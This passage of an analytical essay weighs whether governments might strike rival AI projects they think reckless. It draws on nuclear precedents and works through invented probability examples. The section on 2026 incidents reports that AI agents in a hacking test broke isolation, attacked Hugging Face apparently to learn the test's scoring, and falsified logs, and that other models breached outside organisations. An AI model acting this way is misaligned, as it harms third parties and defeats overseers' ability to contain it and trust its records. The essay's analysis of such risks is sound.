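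Even genuine documents could mislead, because a laboratory that tests its models thoroughly will have more alarming results on file than one that hardly tests them. A spy who stole both sets of files might well conclude that the more careful laboratory was the reckless one. Intelligence agencies have made confident mistakes about easier subjects, such as Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. Stolen files also wouldn't contain what the developer itself doesn't know, such as the goals a model has acquired in training.

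### The incidents of 2026

Incidents are harder to dismiss than inferences from chip purchases, and in 2026 there were several that a foreign government could cite.

The best-documented incident took place in July, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, adds that the agents falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

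The timing may worry a foreign government more than the number of agents. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then acted to contain them, and in August it published its report alongside those of the outside groups METR and Redwood Research.

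In June, an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for health data. Australia disclosed this later, VOA reports. The breach was much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but the victim was a US ally's government. A Chinese official could ask what such agents might open by accident in China, which the United States regards as a rival.

Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) traces the breaches to misconfigured tests dating back to April, and reports that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. The public therefore learned of the breaches up to three months after they happened. Both companies say they later paused some of their riskier work.

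US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but probably not in response to the attack. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

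China's leaders had an obvious opportunity to accuse American companies of carelessness, but their public remarks were mild. Xi Jinping called for human control of AI in general terms at the White House in September, as he did later in Shenzhen, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). A few days after the White House remarks, a foreign ministry spokesman welcomed talks with Washington and asked for a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Governments are usually polite around a summit they want to succeed, so these remarks reveal little about what Chinese intelligence officers concluded.

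An accuser could cite these incidents as evidence of recklessness, since two leading companies let their models attack outsiders within about four months and one of them took a week to recognise its own agents. The companies could answer that the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches happened during tests for dangerous abilities, which a careless developer might not run. They also stopped the models, so control was not fully lost. The incidents are good evidence that the two companies' precautions were inadequate for the agents they had in 2026. They are weaker evidence about how the same companies would handle a superintelligence, since a developer may tighten its precautions after such incidents, or find that precautions that work for today's agents fail against a much more capable system.

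### Why might each side think the other worse?

A government can send officials into domestic laboratories to question the engineers. It will hear about precautions that were never made public and the accidents they prevented. In a rival's laboratories, it mostly sees the accidents that happened. Even if both countries' laboratories were equally careful, each government would know of more precautions at home. If it assumed that precautions it couldn't see didn't exist, it would consider the rival more careless.

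Differences in disclosure can also distort the comparison. All three incidents involved American companies, and outsiders know about them because a company, a victim or a government reported them. An observer who counted only public incidents would conclude that the countries that report the most are the most dangerous. If an observer instead suspected a secretive country of hiding its accidents, no number of months without a reported accident could disprove the suspicion.

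With so little direct evidence, officials may fall back on what they think of the rival's political system. The Remler report, an American example, argues that the most significant risks of Chinese AI come from the political system that builds it and "flow from the nature of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. It complains that researchers have exaggerated the risks of technology built under the rule of law, meaning American technology, while excusing Chinese developers. The report came out in June 2026, a month before OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain how their models had attacked outsiders.

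Remler also describes Chinese precautions. Developers must register their public AI products with the state, hand over documentation and pass a mandatory security assessment before deployment. Remler discounts these measures as instruments of political control, with some reason, since the rules require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and a 2025 Chinese framework lists challenges to the existing social order among its safety risks. But an assessment used for censorship can still catch a dangerous flaw. One would have to examine the tests themselves to find out whether they do, because the character of the ruling party does not settle that question.

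Some of Remler's evidence comes from the models themselves. For instance, agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is a better reason for concern than any evidence about Leninism, but it only shows how easily an outsider could misuse the agents. A model that resists outsiders could still escape its developers' control.

Chinese writers have reasoned similarly about the United States. Remler cites Chinese military commentators who argued in 2023 that Western AI systems learn from data full of Western political values and could subtly influence their users. They feared ideological infiltration, a different danger from an uncontrolled superintelligence, but like Remler they judged a system's danger partly by the society that made it.

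The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that, after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. American models had themselves carried out cyberattacks that year without anyone ordering them to.

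A rival's political system can still be evidence of recklessness. A government that punishes people for reporting bad news may never learn that a training run has gone wrong, and a company racing to please investors may not want to know. But an official might mistakenly count the same fact twice, first suspecting Chinese laboratories of carelessness because China is secretive, then treating each laboratory's secrecy as further proof.

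### How often would an alarm be false?

Suppose that 10% of rival projects are reckless, and that a warning sign, such as a developer abruptly ceasing to publish safety reports, appears in 60% of reckless projects and 20% of careful ones. (All the figures here are invented.) Among 100 projects, 10 are reckless and 6 of them show the sign. The other 90 are careful, and 18 of them show it too. The probability that a project showing the sign is reckless is therefore

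6 / (6 + 18) = 25%

The sign is three times as common among reckless projects as among careful ones, but three out of four alarms are false because careful projects far outnumber reckless ones. The sign is also absent from 4 of the 10 reckless projects.

A government that was very afraid of missing a reckless project could watch for vaguer signs. Suppose 10 out of 100 projects are reckless, and these signs appear in 90% of reckless projects and 50% of careful ones. The government would miss only 1 reckless project, but it would suspect 45 careful projects along with the 9 reckless ones, so only one in six of the projects it suspected would be reckless.

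Whether a sign of recklessness leads to an attack depends on how dangerous a reckless project is. Suppose a reckless project has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe and a careful one 2%. The first sign raises the government's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 6.8% to 14%, which is still below the 20% at which the attacker in the earlier example would strike. A second sign, equally informative and independent of the first, would raise the probability of recklessness to 50% and the chance of catastrophe to 26%. The government would now attack, and half of the projects it attacked on such evidence would be careful.

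Signs of recklessness are rarely independent, though. A company worried about spies might both stop publishing safety reports and bar its engineers from speaking at conferences. An analyst who counted these as two separate warnings would estimate a 50% chance that the project is reckless when the evidence justified little more than 25%.

Prejudice matters at least as much. A government might assume from the start, because of the rival's political system, that 30% of the rival's projects are reckless. Before seeing any sign of recklessness, it would put the chance of catastrophe at about 16% and hold back. After a single sign, it would put the chance that the project is reckless at 56% and the chance of catastrophe at 29%, so it would attack. The government that started at 10% did not attack after seeing the same sign.

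These calculations assume that developers don't try to manipulate the sign. A reckless developer could avoid showing it by continuing to publish reassuring reports. If half of the reckless developers that would have shown the sign did this, only 3 reckless projects would show it alongside the 18 careful ones, and the probability that a project showing the sign is reckless would fall to 14%. A sign that is hard to hide, such as a break-in at another company, is therefore better evidence than one a developer can avoid by publishing reports.

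### How could an accused state answer?

An accused state could publish more test results, let outsiders examine its laboratories or explain the event that caused the alarm, but this would reassure its rival only if officials there believed the information.

American companies will soon have somewhat more evidence of caution to show. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies set dates for carrying out an accord they had signed with the White House. By 31 December they are to form internal teams, hire external auditors to monitor model safety and announce how they will keep models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways". They aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. The controls address the sort of failure that the 2026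 incidents exposed. But a Chinese official could dismiss them as readily as Remler dismisses China's security assessments, because the accord is voluntary and the companies hire the auditors themselves. MercoPress's *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (September 2026) reports the accord's voluntary status. An auditor chosen by both governments would be more convincing but would also see more secrets.

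Asking for an explanation helps careful projects that can give one, but may endanger those that can't. Suppose the accusing government questions all 24 projects that showed the warning sign, of which 18 are careful and 6 reckless. Of the careful projects, 12 give a convincing explanation and 6 refuse because it would reveal valuable secrets. Of the reckless projects, 1 bluffs successfully and 5 fail. Only 1 of the 13 projects that satisfied the government is reckless, or about 8%. Of the 11 that did not, 5 are reckless, or 45%, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 24%. Before asking, the government had no reason to attack any of the 24. It now has reason to attack 11, including the 6 careful projects that refused to reveal their secrets.

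A quick explanation of an AI incident would usually reveal less than an inspection. The United States and China agreed on a way to send such explanations in September 2026, when they announced a communication channel for AI incidents and agreed to hold the Super Intelligence Dialogue. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly the same except that the White House uses "SI" and the Chinese State Council uses "AI". But the announcement gave no starting date, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share.

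The dialogue has moved a little faster than the channel. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the talks, have held a first session and agreed to meet again before the end of November. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent has suggested the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control.

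Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, both governments would first have to require their own large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side and probably appoint technical staff. He thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. An attack on a Chinese company like the one on Hugging Face would have called for a message to Beijing under Triolo's threshold, but might not have under Chan's. Because OpenAI took until 20 July to identify its agents, a hotline could not have carried an accurate explanation until a week after the attack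 ended. By then the victim's government might have reached its own conclusion about who had attacked and why.

On 10 November, Bessent said that the US-China AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

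The Shenzhen summit did not visibly settle these questions. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Donald Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", a change from his earlier resistance to regulation. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would take place. As of early December, the channel appears to be an agreement to build a hotline, with no public sign that the two governments have used it.

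If the channel does open, a government that reports an accident will give its rival evidence of carelessness. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. It would also depend on how each side uses the other's accident reports, because a government will stop sending them if it expects them to strengthen the case for a strike.

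## Have states attacked dangerous projects because they thought the owner reckless?

The closest precedents for a strike on an AI project are attacks on nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state targeted nuclear facilities in a country that had no nuclear weapons. His survey ends before the recent strikes on Iran. Many of these attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Britain was already at war with Germany when it sent commandos against a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942, so it had reason to attack whether or not it thought Hitler reckless. Peacetime strikes, and strikes that governments planned and then dropped, are better evidence of whether the owner's character mattered.

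Officials in these cases sometimes called the owner reckless, meaning that its leader might start a war, not that its engineers might lose control of the weapon.

### Russell's ultimatum

In the late 1940s the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the danger of a catastrophe nobody wanted could justify threatening war. The Spectator (1947) described a talk in which he imagined millions dead, civilisation gone, and perhaps a few survivors in Patagonia and the Arctic. He thought resolutions outlawing the bomb were futile. He thought international inspection, which an American report had proposed in 1946, might stop states from making bombs in peacetime, but he did not see how it could stop them once a war had begun. He could find no remedy except a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons.

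The United States alone had the bomb until 1949, and Russell hoped it could frighten the Soviet Union into accepting world government or international control of atomic energy. Perkins (1994) distinguishes two things people may mean when they say Russell advocated preventive war. One is that the West ought to attack, now or soon. The other is that it ought to attack if the Soviets refused those terms. Russell publicly took the second position, imagining a powerful alliance telling Moscow that it could join on those terms or face war.

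In private he was blunter. He wrote to a friend on 1 September 1945, about three weeks after the bombing of Nagasaki, that preventive war was the only way to save the world but that he would never advocate it, according to a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," according to The Spectator (1996).

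Russell thought two armed rivals with no authority above them were dangerous enough, even if Soviet leaders were not unusually rash. He aimed the threat at Moscow because the United States already had the weapon and he expected the Soviet Union to resist renouncing it. Unlike an ordinary plan of conquest, his proposal let the Soviets avoid war by accepting his condition. But they would have had to entrust their security to an authority set up under American threats, so an ultimatum meant to save everybody would have looked to them much like a demand for submission.

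No government adopted the proposal. Russell seems to have changed his mind only after he learned that the Soviets also had the hydrogen bomb. In the terms used earlier, *W*, the harm from attacking, had grown about as large as the catastrophe he wanted to prevent. He still feared extinction, but that fear was now a reason not to make the threat.

### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

John F. Kennedy, unlike Russell, could have ordered an attack. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that his administration did more than talk about one. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, remembered Kennedy thinking out loud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's few nuclear facilities.

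Kennedy mainly feared the power a bomb would give China. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" because it would so upset world politics. Later that month Kennedy told the National Security Council that China would be America's major antagonist from the late 1960s onwards, and that a Chinese bomb would endanger the American position in Asia. Officials also worried that India and Japan would want bombs of their own. CIA analysts had warned in 1961 that having more nuclear states would raise the chances of one of them taking "irrational and desperate action".

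China's leader, Mao Zedong, made matters worse by talking about nuclear war in what Burr and Richelson call a cavalier way. American specialists considered the Soviet leaders much more responsible about nuclear escalation than the Chinese, and Kennedy seems to have agreed. In the *Saturday Evening Post*, the columnist Stewart Alsop, who had access to the president, titled one column "The Madness of Mao Tse-tung" and wrote that a "few rather small bangs" could solve the problem. Mao's supposed recklessness was part of the case for attacking, but in the surviving records of his own remarks, Kennedy put more weight on China's growing strength.

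In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to force China to sign a nuclear test ban. The options included propaganda, sabotage, a blockade, conventional air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target. Even their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, a hawk, called open military force unrealistic. One argument against force was that it could not solve the commitment problem either, since China might sign the ban under pressure and then break it.

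The Chiefs thought Soviet support could make the difference between escalation and quick Chinese surrender, so the administration approached Moscow. Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May, without success. In July, Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action himself or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb, because those who lacked nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. He may have believed this, but even if he did not, he could hardly have plotted with Washington against another communist country.

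Planning continued without the Soviets. In September 1963, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos to attack China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, deep inside China, without being shot down. He had approved one invasion based on hope, at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, and wanted better intelligence before approving another. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack in December, after Kennedy's assassination. The plan required so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack on the same sites.

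#### Why they held back

In October 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished the first detailed civilian study of what a Chinese bomb would change. He argued that it would not alter the balance of power in Asia for the foreseeable future, because only the United States had weapons that could reach the other's territory. He thought China wanted to deter an attack on its own territory and would probably remain as cautious about military risks as it had been, although its leaders might hope that the bomb would weaken their neighbours' will.

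Robert Komer, a member of the National Security Council staff, told Bundy that there would be less incentive to attack China if it would remain "basically cautious". His memo is the clearest evidence in the episode that a judgement of the owner's character affected the case for a strike, in this instance by weakening it. Johnson based his judgement on China's behaviour, while Alsop relied on Mao's statements.

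In a report of April 1964, Johnson then considered four kinds of attack: an American air raid, a Taiwanese air raid, sabotage by agents inside China and an airdrop of Taiwanese saboteurs. Only the airdrop seemed both possible and deniable, and a team of 100 men could damage a plant but not destroy it. Even a successful attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson concluded that the threat was not serious enough to justify these risks. Bundy and a colleague felt that a summary of Johnson's thinking on the Chinese bomb "defused the issue too much".

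On 15 September 1964, when a Chinese test seemed close, Bundy met the secretaries of state and defence and the head of the CIA. They decided it would be better to let the test happen than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open an attack if war with China broke out for some other reason, and joint action with the Soviets. President Lyndon Johnson agreed the same day. When Bundy sounded out Dobrynin again ten days later, the Soviet ambassador complained of Mao's "personal megalomania" but evidently saw no reason to attack. He took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it would not matter to either superpower.

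Several things held the president back, though Burr and Richelson don't claim to know how much each mattered. He wanted to avoid war with China, above all over Vietnam. He was also weeks from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate. He may have read a summary of Robert Johnson's argument that the bomb would be tolerable. The Soviet refusal ruled out the only kind of strike his advisers still thought worth exploring in peacetime.

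The planners had also misunderstood their target. American intelligence assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for the reactor that would produce it. The bomb that China tested on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium. The uranium plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had been told was incomplete and might never be completed, had been producing suitable material since January. A commando raid on Baotou could have succeeded and still left China with the enriched uranium it already had from Lanzhou. Even a good estimate of *p*, the chance of disaster, would have been of limited use to a president whose estimate of *r*, the share of the danger that a strike would remove, depended on misread photographs.

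Burr and Richelson conclude that the analysts who expected a cautious China were much closer to the truth than Kennedy and Bundy, and that an attack would have done far more harm than good. A single case cannot show that rash talk is always harmless. Moscow's calm also did not last. In August 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities.

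### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Iranian jets had bombed it the previous autumn with little effect. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built "three, four, five bombs" and that another Holocaust would have followed.

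Begin was predicting that an enemy would use nuclear weapons deliberately. Fuhrmann traces this fear partly to the wars Iraq had fought against Israel in 1948 and 1973. He contrasts Iraq with Algeria, which was also undemocratic and may also have wanted nuclear weapons, but had never fought a major war with Israel. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants. If Begin's government had worried only about what dictators do with nuclear weapons, it should have worried about Algeria too.

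Ten years later, Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, made the plainest appeal to Saddam's character. He thought that Saddam's "notoriously mercurial" behaviour magnified the threat of an Iraqi bomb and helped to justify hitting nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War. The United States and Iraq were already at war because Saddam had invaded Kuwait, so his temperament helped to put the nuclear sites on the target list but did not cause the war.

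#### Did the raid slow Iraq down?

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route to the bomb, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Although the programme was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

Defenders and critics of the raid disagree mainly about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Defenders assume that Saddam would have used it to make plutonium. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to that, that inspectors visited it, and that France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had been caught. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, a commentary on Braut-Hegghammer's article, describes the Iraqi programme before 1981 as basically directionless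 and says she found the attack counterproductive.

That is only slightly stronger than "mixed effects". Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, quote her as saying that the most important consequence of the raid was that Iraq's effort changed and intensified. A defender of the raid can still answer that Saddam wanted a bomb eventually, and that the slower route kept him from having one in 1991, when he was fighting the United States. This may be right, but that benefit depended on a war that nobody in 1981 could have foreseen. It is safer to conclude that Israel destroyed a reactor that might have become dangerous and made Saddam want a bomb more. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief from the journal *International Security*, adds that driving a programme underground can give the attacker a false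 sense of security.

### Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran had by then enriched uranium to 60%, well beyond what power stations need and a short step from weapons grade. The day before the war, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had declared Iran in breach of its obligations.

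Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could build a bomb within a year, perhaps within months. He also argued that Iran's government was too dangerous to be allowed such a weapon. But in March, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress that American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without one.

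The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because Netanyahu was talking about how quickly Iran could make a bomb and the agencies were talking about whether it had decided to. A government that wants to attack because a rival could build a bomb quickly has to assume something about whether the rival will choose to, and that assumption depends heavily on what it thinks of the rival's leaders. American leaders had reasoned this way before. Fuhrmann notes that George W. Bush objected to an Iranian bomb because Iran's government was "non-transparent".

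Estimates of the damage differed. Donald Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated, in an early assessment that leaked within days, that they had set Iran's nuclear programme back by a few months. In July the Pentagon put the delay at up to two years. The IAEA had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. After the attack Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, which made the programme harder to monitor and left inspectors unable to establish what had become of the uranium.

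In June 2025, American officials said they were not trying to overthrow Iran's government, although Trump mused publicly about regime change the same day. The United States and Israel had wider aims when they attacked again on 28 February 2026. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump spoke of destroying Iran's missiles and navy as well as denying it a nuclear weapon, and he urged Iranians to take over their government.

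Gabbard told the Senate in written testimony the following month that the 2025 strikes had destroyed Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. If she was right, the attackers had widened their aims even though the nuclear danger had shrunk. They could reply that the missiles were dangerous in themselves and that the enriched uranium was still missing. But fear of an Iranian bomb alone does not explain a war against the navy. A strike on a dangerous project can turn into a war against its owner, particularly when the attacker believes the owner is what makes the project dangerous.

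### What predicts an attack?

Famous cases may mislead. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so, and tested statistically what made this more likely. The targets in their study were states without nuclear weapons.

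States have fairly often given serious consideration to attacking other countries' nuclear programs. Indian leaders looked at bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta more than once in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi approved a plan that was called off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant in the 1970s when it saw what looked like preparations for a nuclear test. American officials were ready to risk war with North Korea in 1994, until a diplomatic deal ended the crisis for a time. Actual attacks are rarer, with 16 between 1942 and 2007 by a definition that includes wartime raids.

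Three things made a state more likely to attack or to think seriously about it:

- the two states had fought each other before
- the owner of the programme was highly autocratic
- the two states had very different interests in foreign policy

Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate for past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, a result unlikely to arise by chance. Another team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure. This rules out a calculation error, but it does not check whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases correctly. With so few attacks to study, a handful of doubtful classifications could affect the estimate.

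The second factor comes closest to recklessness. Fuhrmann argues that parliaments and courts restrain democratic leaders, while an autocrat is freer to make threats or to use the bomb first in a crisis. In the 2009 draft of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps say directly that states are more likely to attack when they believe the owner might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

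But a score for autocracy does not measure what the attacker believed. A democracy may find it easier to justify bombing a dictatorship than another democracy, whatever it thinks of the dictator's self-control. Fuhrmann points out that every state without nuclear weapons that suffered a strike was undemocratic, but governments have also considered striking democracies. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984. The Pakistani officials feared India as an enemy, and it is unlikely that they thought its prime ministers faced too few constitutional checks.

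The study also found that the prospect of military retaliation and the fear of international condemnation did little to deter attackers. Individual cases cast some doubt on this. India left Kahuta alone partly because officials expected condemnation. In 2007, Israel asked the United States to bomb a Syrian reactor. President George W. Bush thought the mission itself would be easy but refused because he expected "severe blowback", and Israel then bombed the reactor itself. Fear of war also helped restrain the United States over China and North Korea.

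Part of the answer may be that the data group strikes that were only considered with strikes that were carried out. Lyndon Johnson's decision not to attack China's nuclear program in 1964 and Menachem Begin's decision to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 both count as cases in which a state seriously considered a strike. Fear of retaliation may do little to stop a frightened government from planning an attack but a great deal to stop it from launching one. If a government has reason to fear a rival's AI project, the important question is whether it would launch an attack, and past plans that were never carried out are probably a better guide to that than the average across all cases.

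### Deliberate use and accidents

In all these cases except Russell's, the attacker or would-be attacker mostly feared what the owner would choose to do. Those who proposed bombing Lanzhou, for example, did not do so out of fear that Chinese engineers might set off a bomb by mistake. People who fear a reckless AI project fear an outcome that its developers are also trying to avoid, which changes what we can learn from these precedents.

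Robert Johnson could reassure Washington by arguing that Mao would not dare to use the bomb, since the United States would destroy him if he did. That argument would not work for an AI accident. The threat of retaliation cannot make engineers understand their own system, and if the system escapes there may be nobody left to punish. A rival's caution would also be less reassuring, because a cautious AI developer must also be competent to prevent an accident, while Mao only had to decide not to fire.

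Past hostility should also matter less when a government fears losing control of AI. Fuhrmann calls it unthinkable that the United States would have attacked British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s, because Britain was an ally and its bomb was no threat. The fear of losing control extends to allies' AI projects, though Washington would presumably try to persuade London rather than bomb it. A government alarmed only by its enemies' projects would be acting like the attackers in the nuclear cases, probably out of the same fear.

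The targets also differ. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed them. Governments have considered striking the nuclear facilities of states that already had the bomb, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969, but they have almost never done it. The exception in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq, which fired missiles at Israel's nuclear facility at Dimona during the 1991 war and missed. On this point, the precedents suggest that restraint is more likely between the United States and China, since both have nuclear weapons.

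When the danger is an accident that neither side wants, there is also more room for help. Israel had nothing to offer Saddam Hussein that would have made an Iraqi bomb acceptable. A government that feared a rival's carelessness could offer it better methods for controlling its AI, and the rival would have its own reason to use them. The rival might still refuse if it suspected the methods were meant to spy on its project or slow it down.

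## Would a strike on an AI project reduce the danger, and how likely is one?

If a careless rival refuses help, the worried government may return to the idea of attacking. Whether an attack makes sense depends heavily on *r*, the share of the danger it would remove. Israel could hope for a high *r* at Osirak because the danger it feared came from one reactor, though historians still argue about what the raid achieved. An AI project is harder to stop by destroying a building.

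### What would an attacker have to destroy?

A project to build advanced AI needs chips, electricity and engineers, and it produces a file of weights. Missiles can destroy the chips and cut off the electricity. But few engineers work inside the data centres, so most would survive a strike and still know what they had learned. The developer can also keep copies of the weights at other sites and could continue from any copy that survived.

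The hardware is the weakest point, because large data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful state could slow any rebuilding by blocking the supply of the best chips for months or years. But Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training to another one, and that developers depend less and less on having all their machines in one place.

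How long an attack would delay a project also depends on when it came. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is training a model on ten equal data centres, that the training takes six months, and that its speed is proportional to the number of sites. An attack on the first day that destroys eight sites stretches the training to 30 months, a delay of two years unless the developer finds more chips. If the attack comes after five months and a copy of the partly trained model survives, the two remaining sites can do the last month's work in five months, so the delay is only four months. Once the training is over, an attacker can no longer prevent the model from existing and can only limit how many copies the developer runs.

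An attack is therefore most effective at the start of a project, when the attacker knows least about the model. A government that waited for proof that the model was dangerous would probably attack when it was least effective to do so.

The delay raises *r* only if somebody uses the time to learn how to control such systems or to negotiate a limit on them. If the rival starts again two years later and takes the same risks, the attacker has postponed the catastrophe without making it less likely, although the two extra years are still very valuable to the people who live through them.

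### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

States are able to hit data centres. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Commercial data centres are large buildings at known addresses, and a regional power could reach several of them even while it was under attack.

The attacks are weaker evidence about *r*. Disrupting Amazon's cloud computing service in two small countries is very different from ending a research project whose staff, weights and spare chips are spread across a continent. Iran could do harm by hitting any target, but a government trying to stop a superintelligence would have to hit almost everything that mattered to the project.

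The cost of attacking, *W*, was also unusually low for Iran. It was already fighting the United States, and neither of the countries it hit has nuclear weapons. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would start a war between nuclear powers.

### Would the threat of an attack work?

Under MAIM, states would ideally never have to carry out a serious attack, because the threat would be enough. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted this in a 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr has since restated their case, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither could expect intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which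 to attack.

They also doubted that a credible threat would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its AI project loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well carry on. This argument is incomplete, because an attack would do other damage and could lead to a wider war. But it has force if the attack might fail. Take a state that values success at 100 and is certain that its rival will attack and do 10 in other damage. If attacks stop projects 80% of the time, carrying on is still worth 10 (a 20% chance of 100, minus the damage), while stopping is worth nothing. If attacks work 95% of the time, carrying on is worth −5, and the state does better to stop. So the threat of an attack that is likely but not certain to work may not deter a state that badly wants its project to succeed.

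Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to block the attack. That would give a threatened developer a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to attack early. The three RAND researchers feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studied the other's laboratories with near paranoia.

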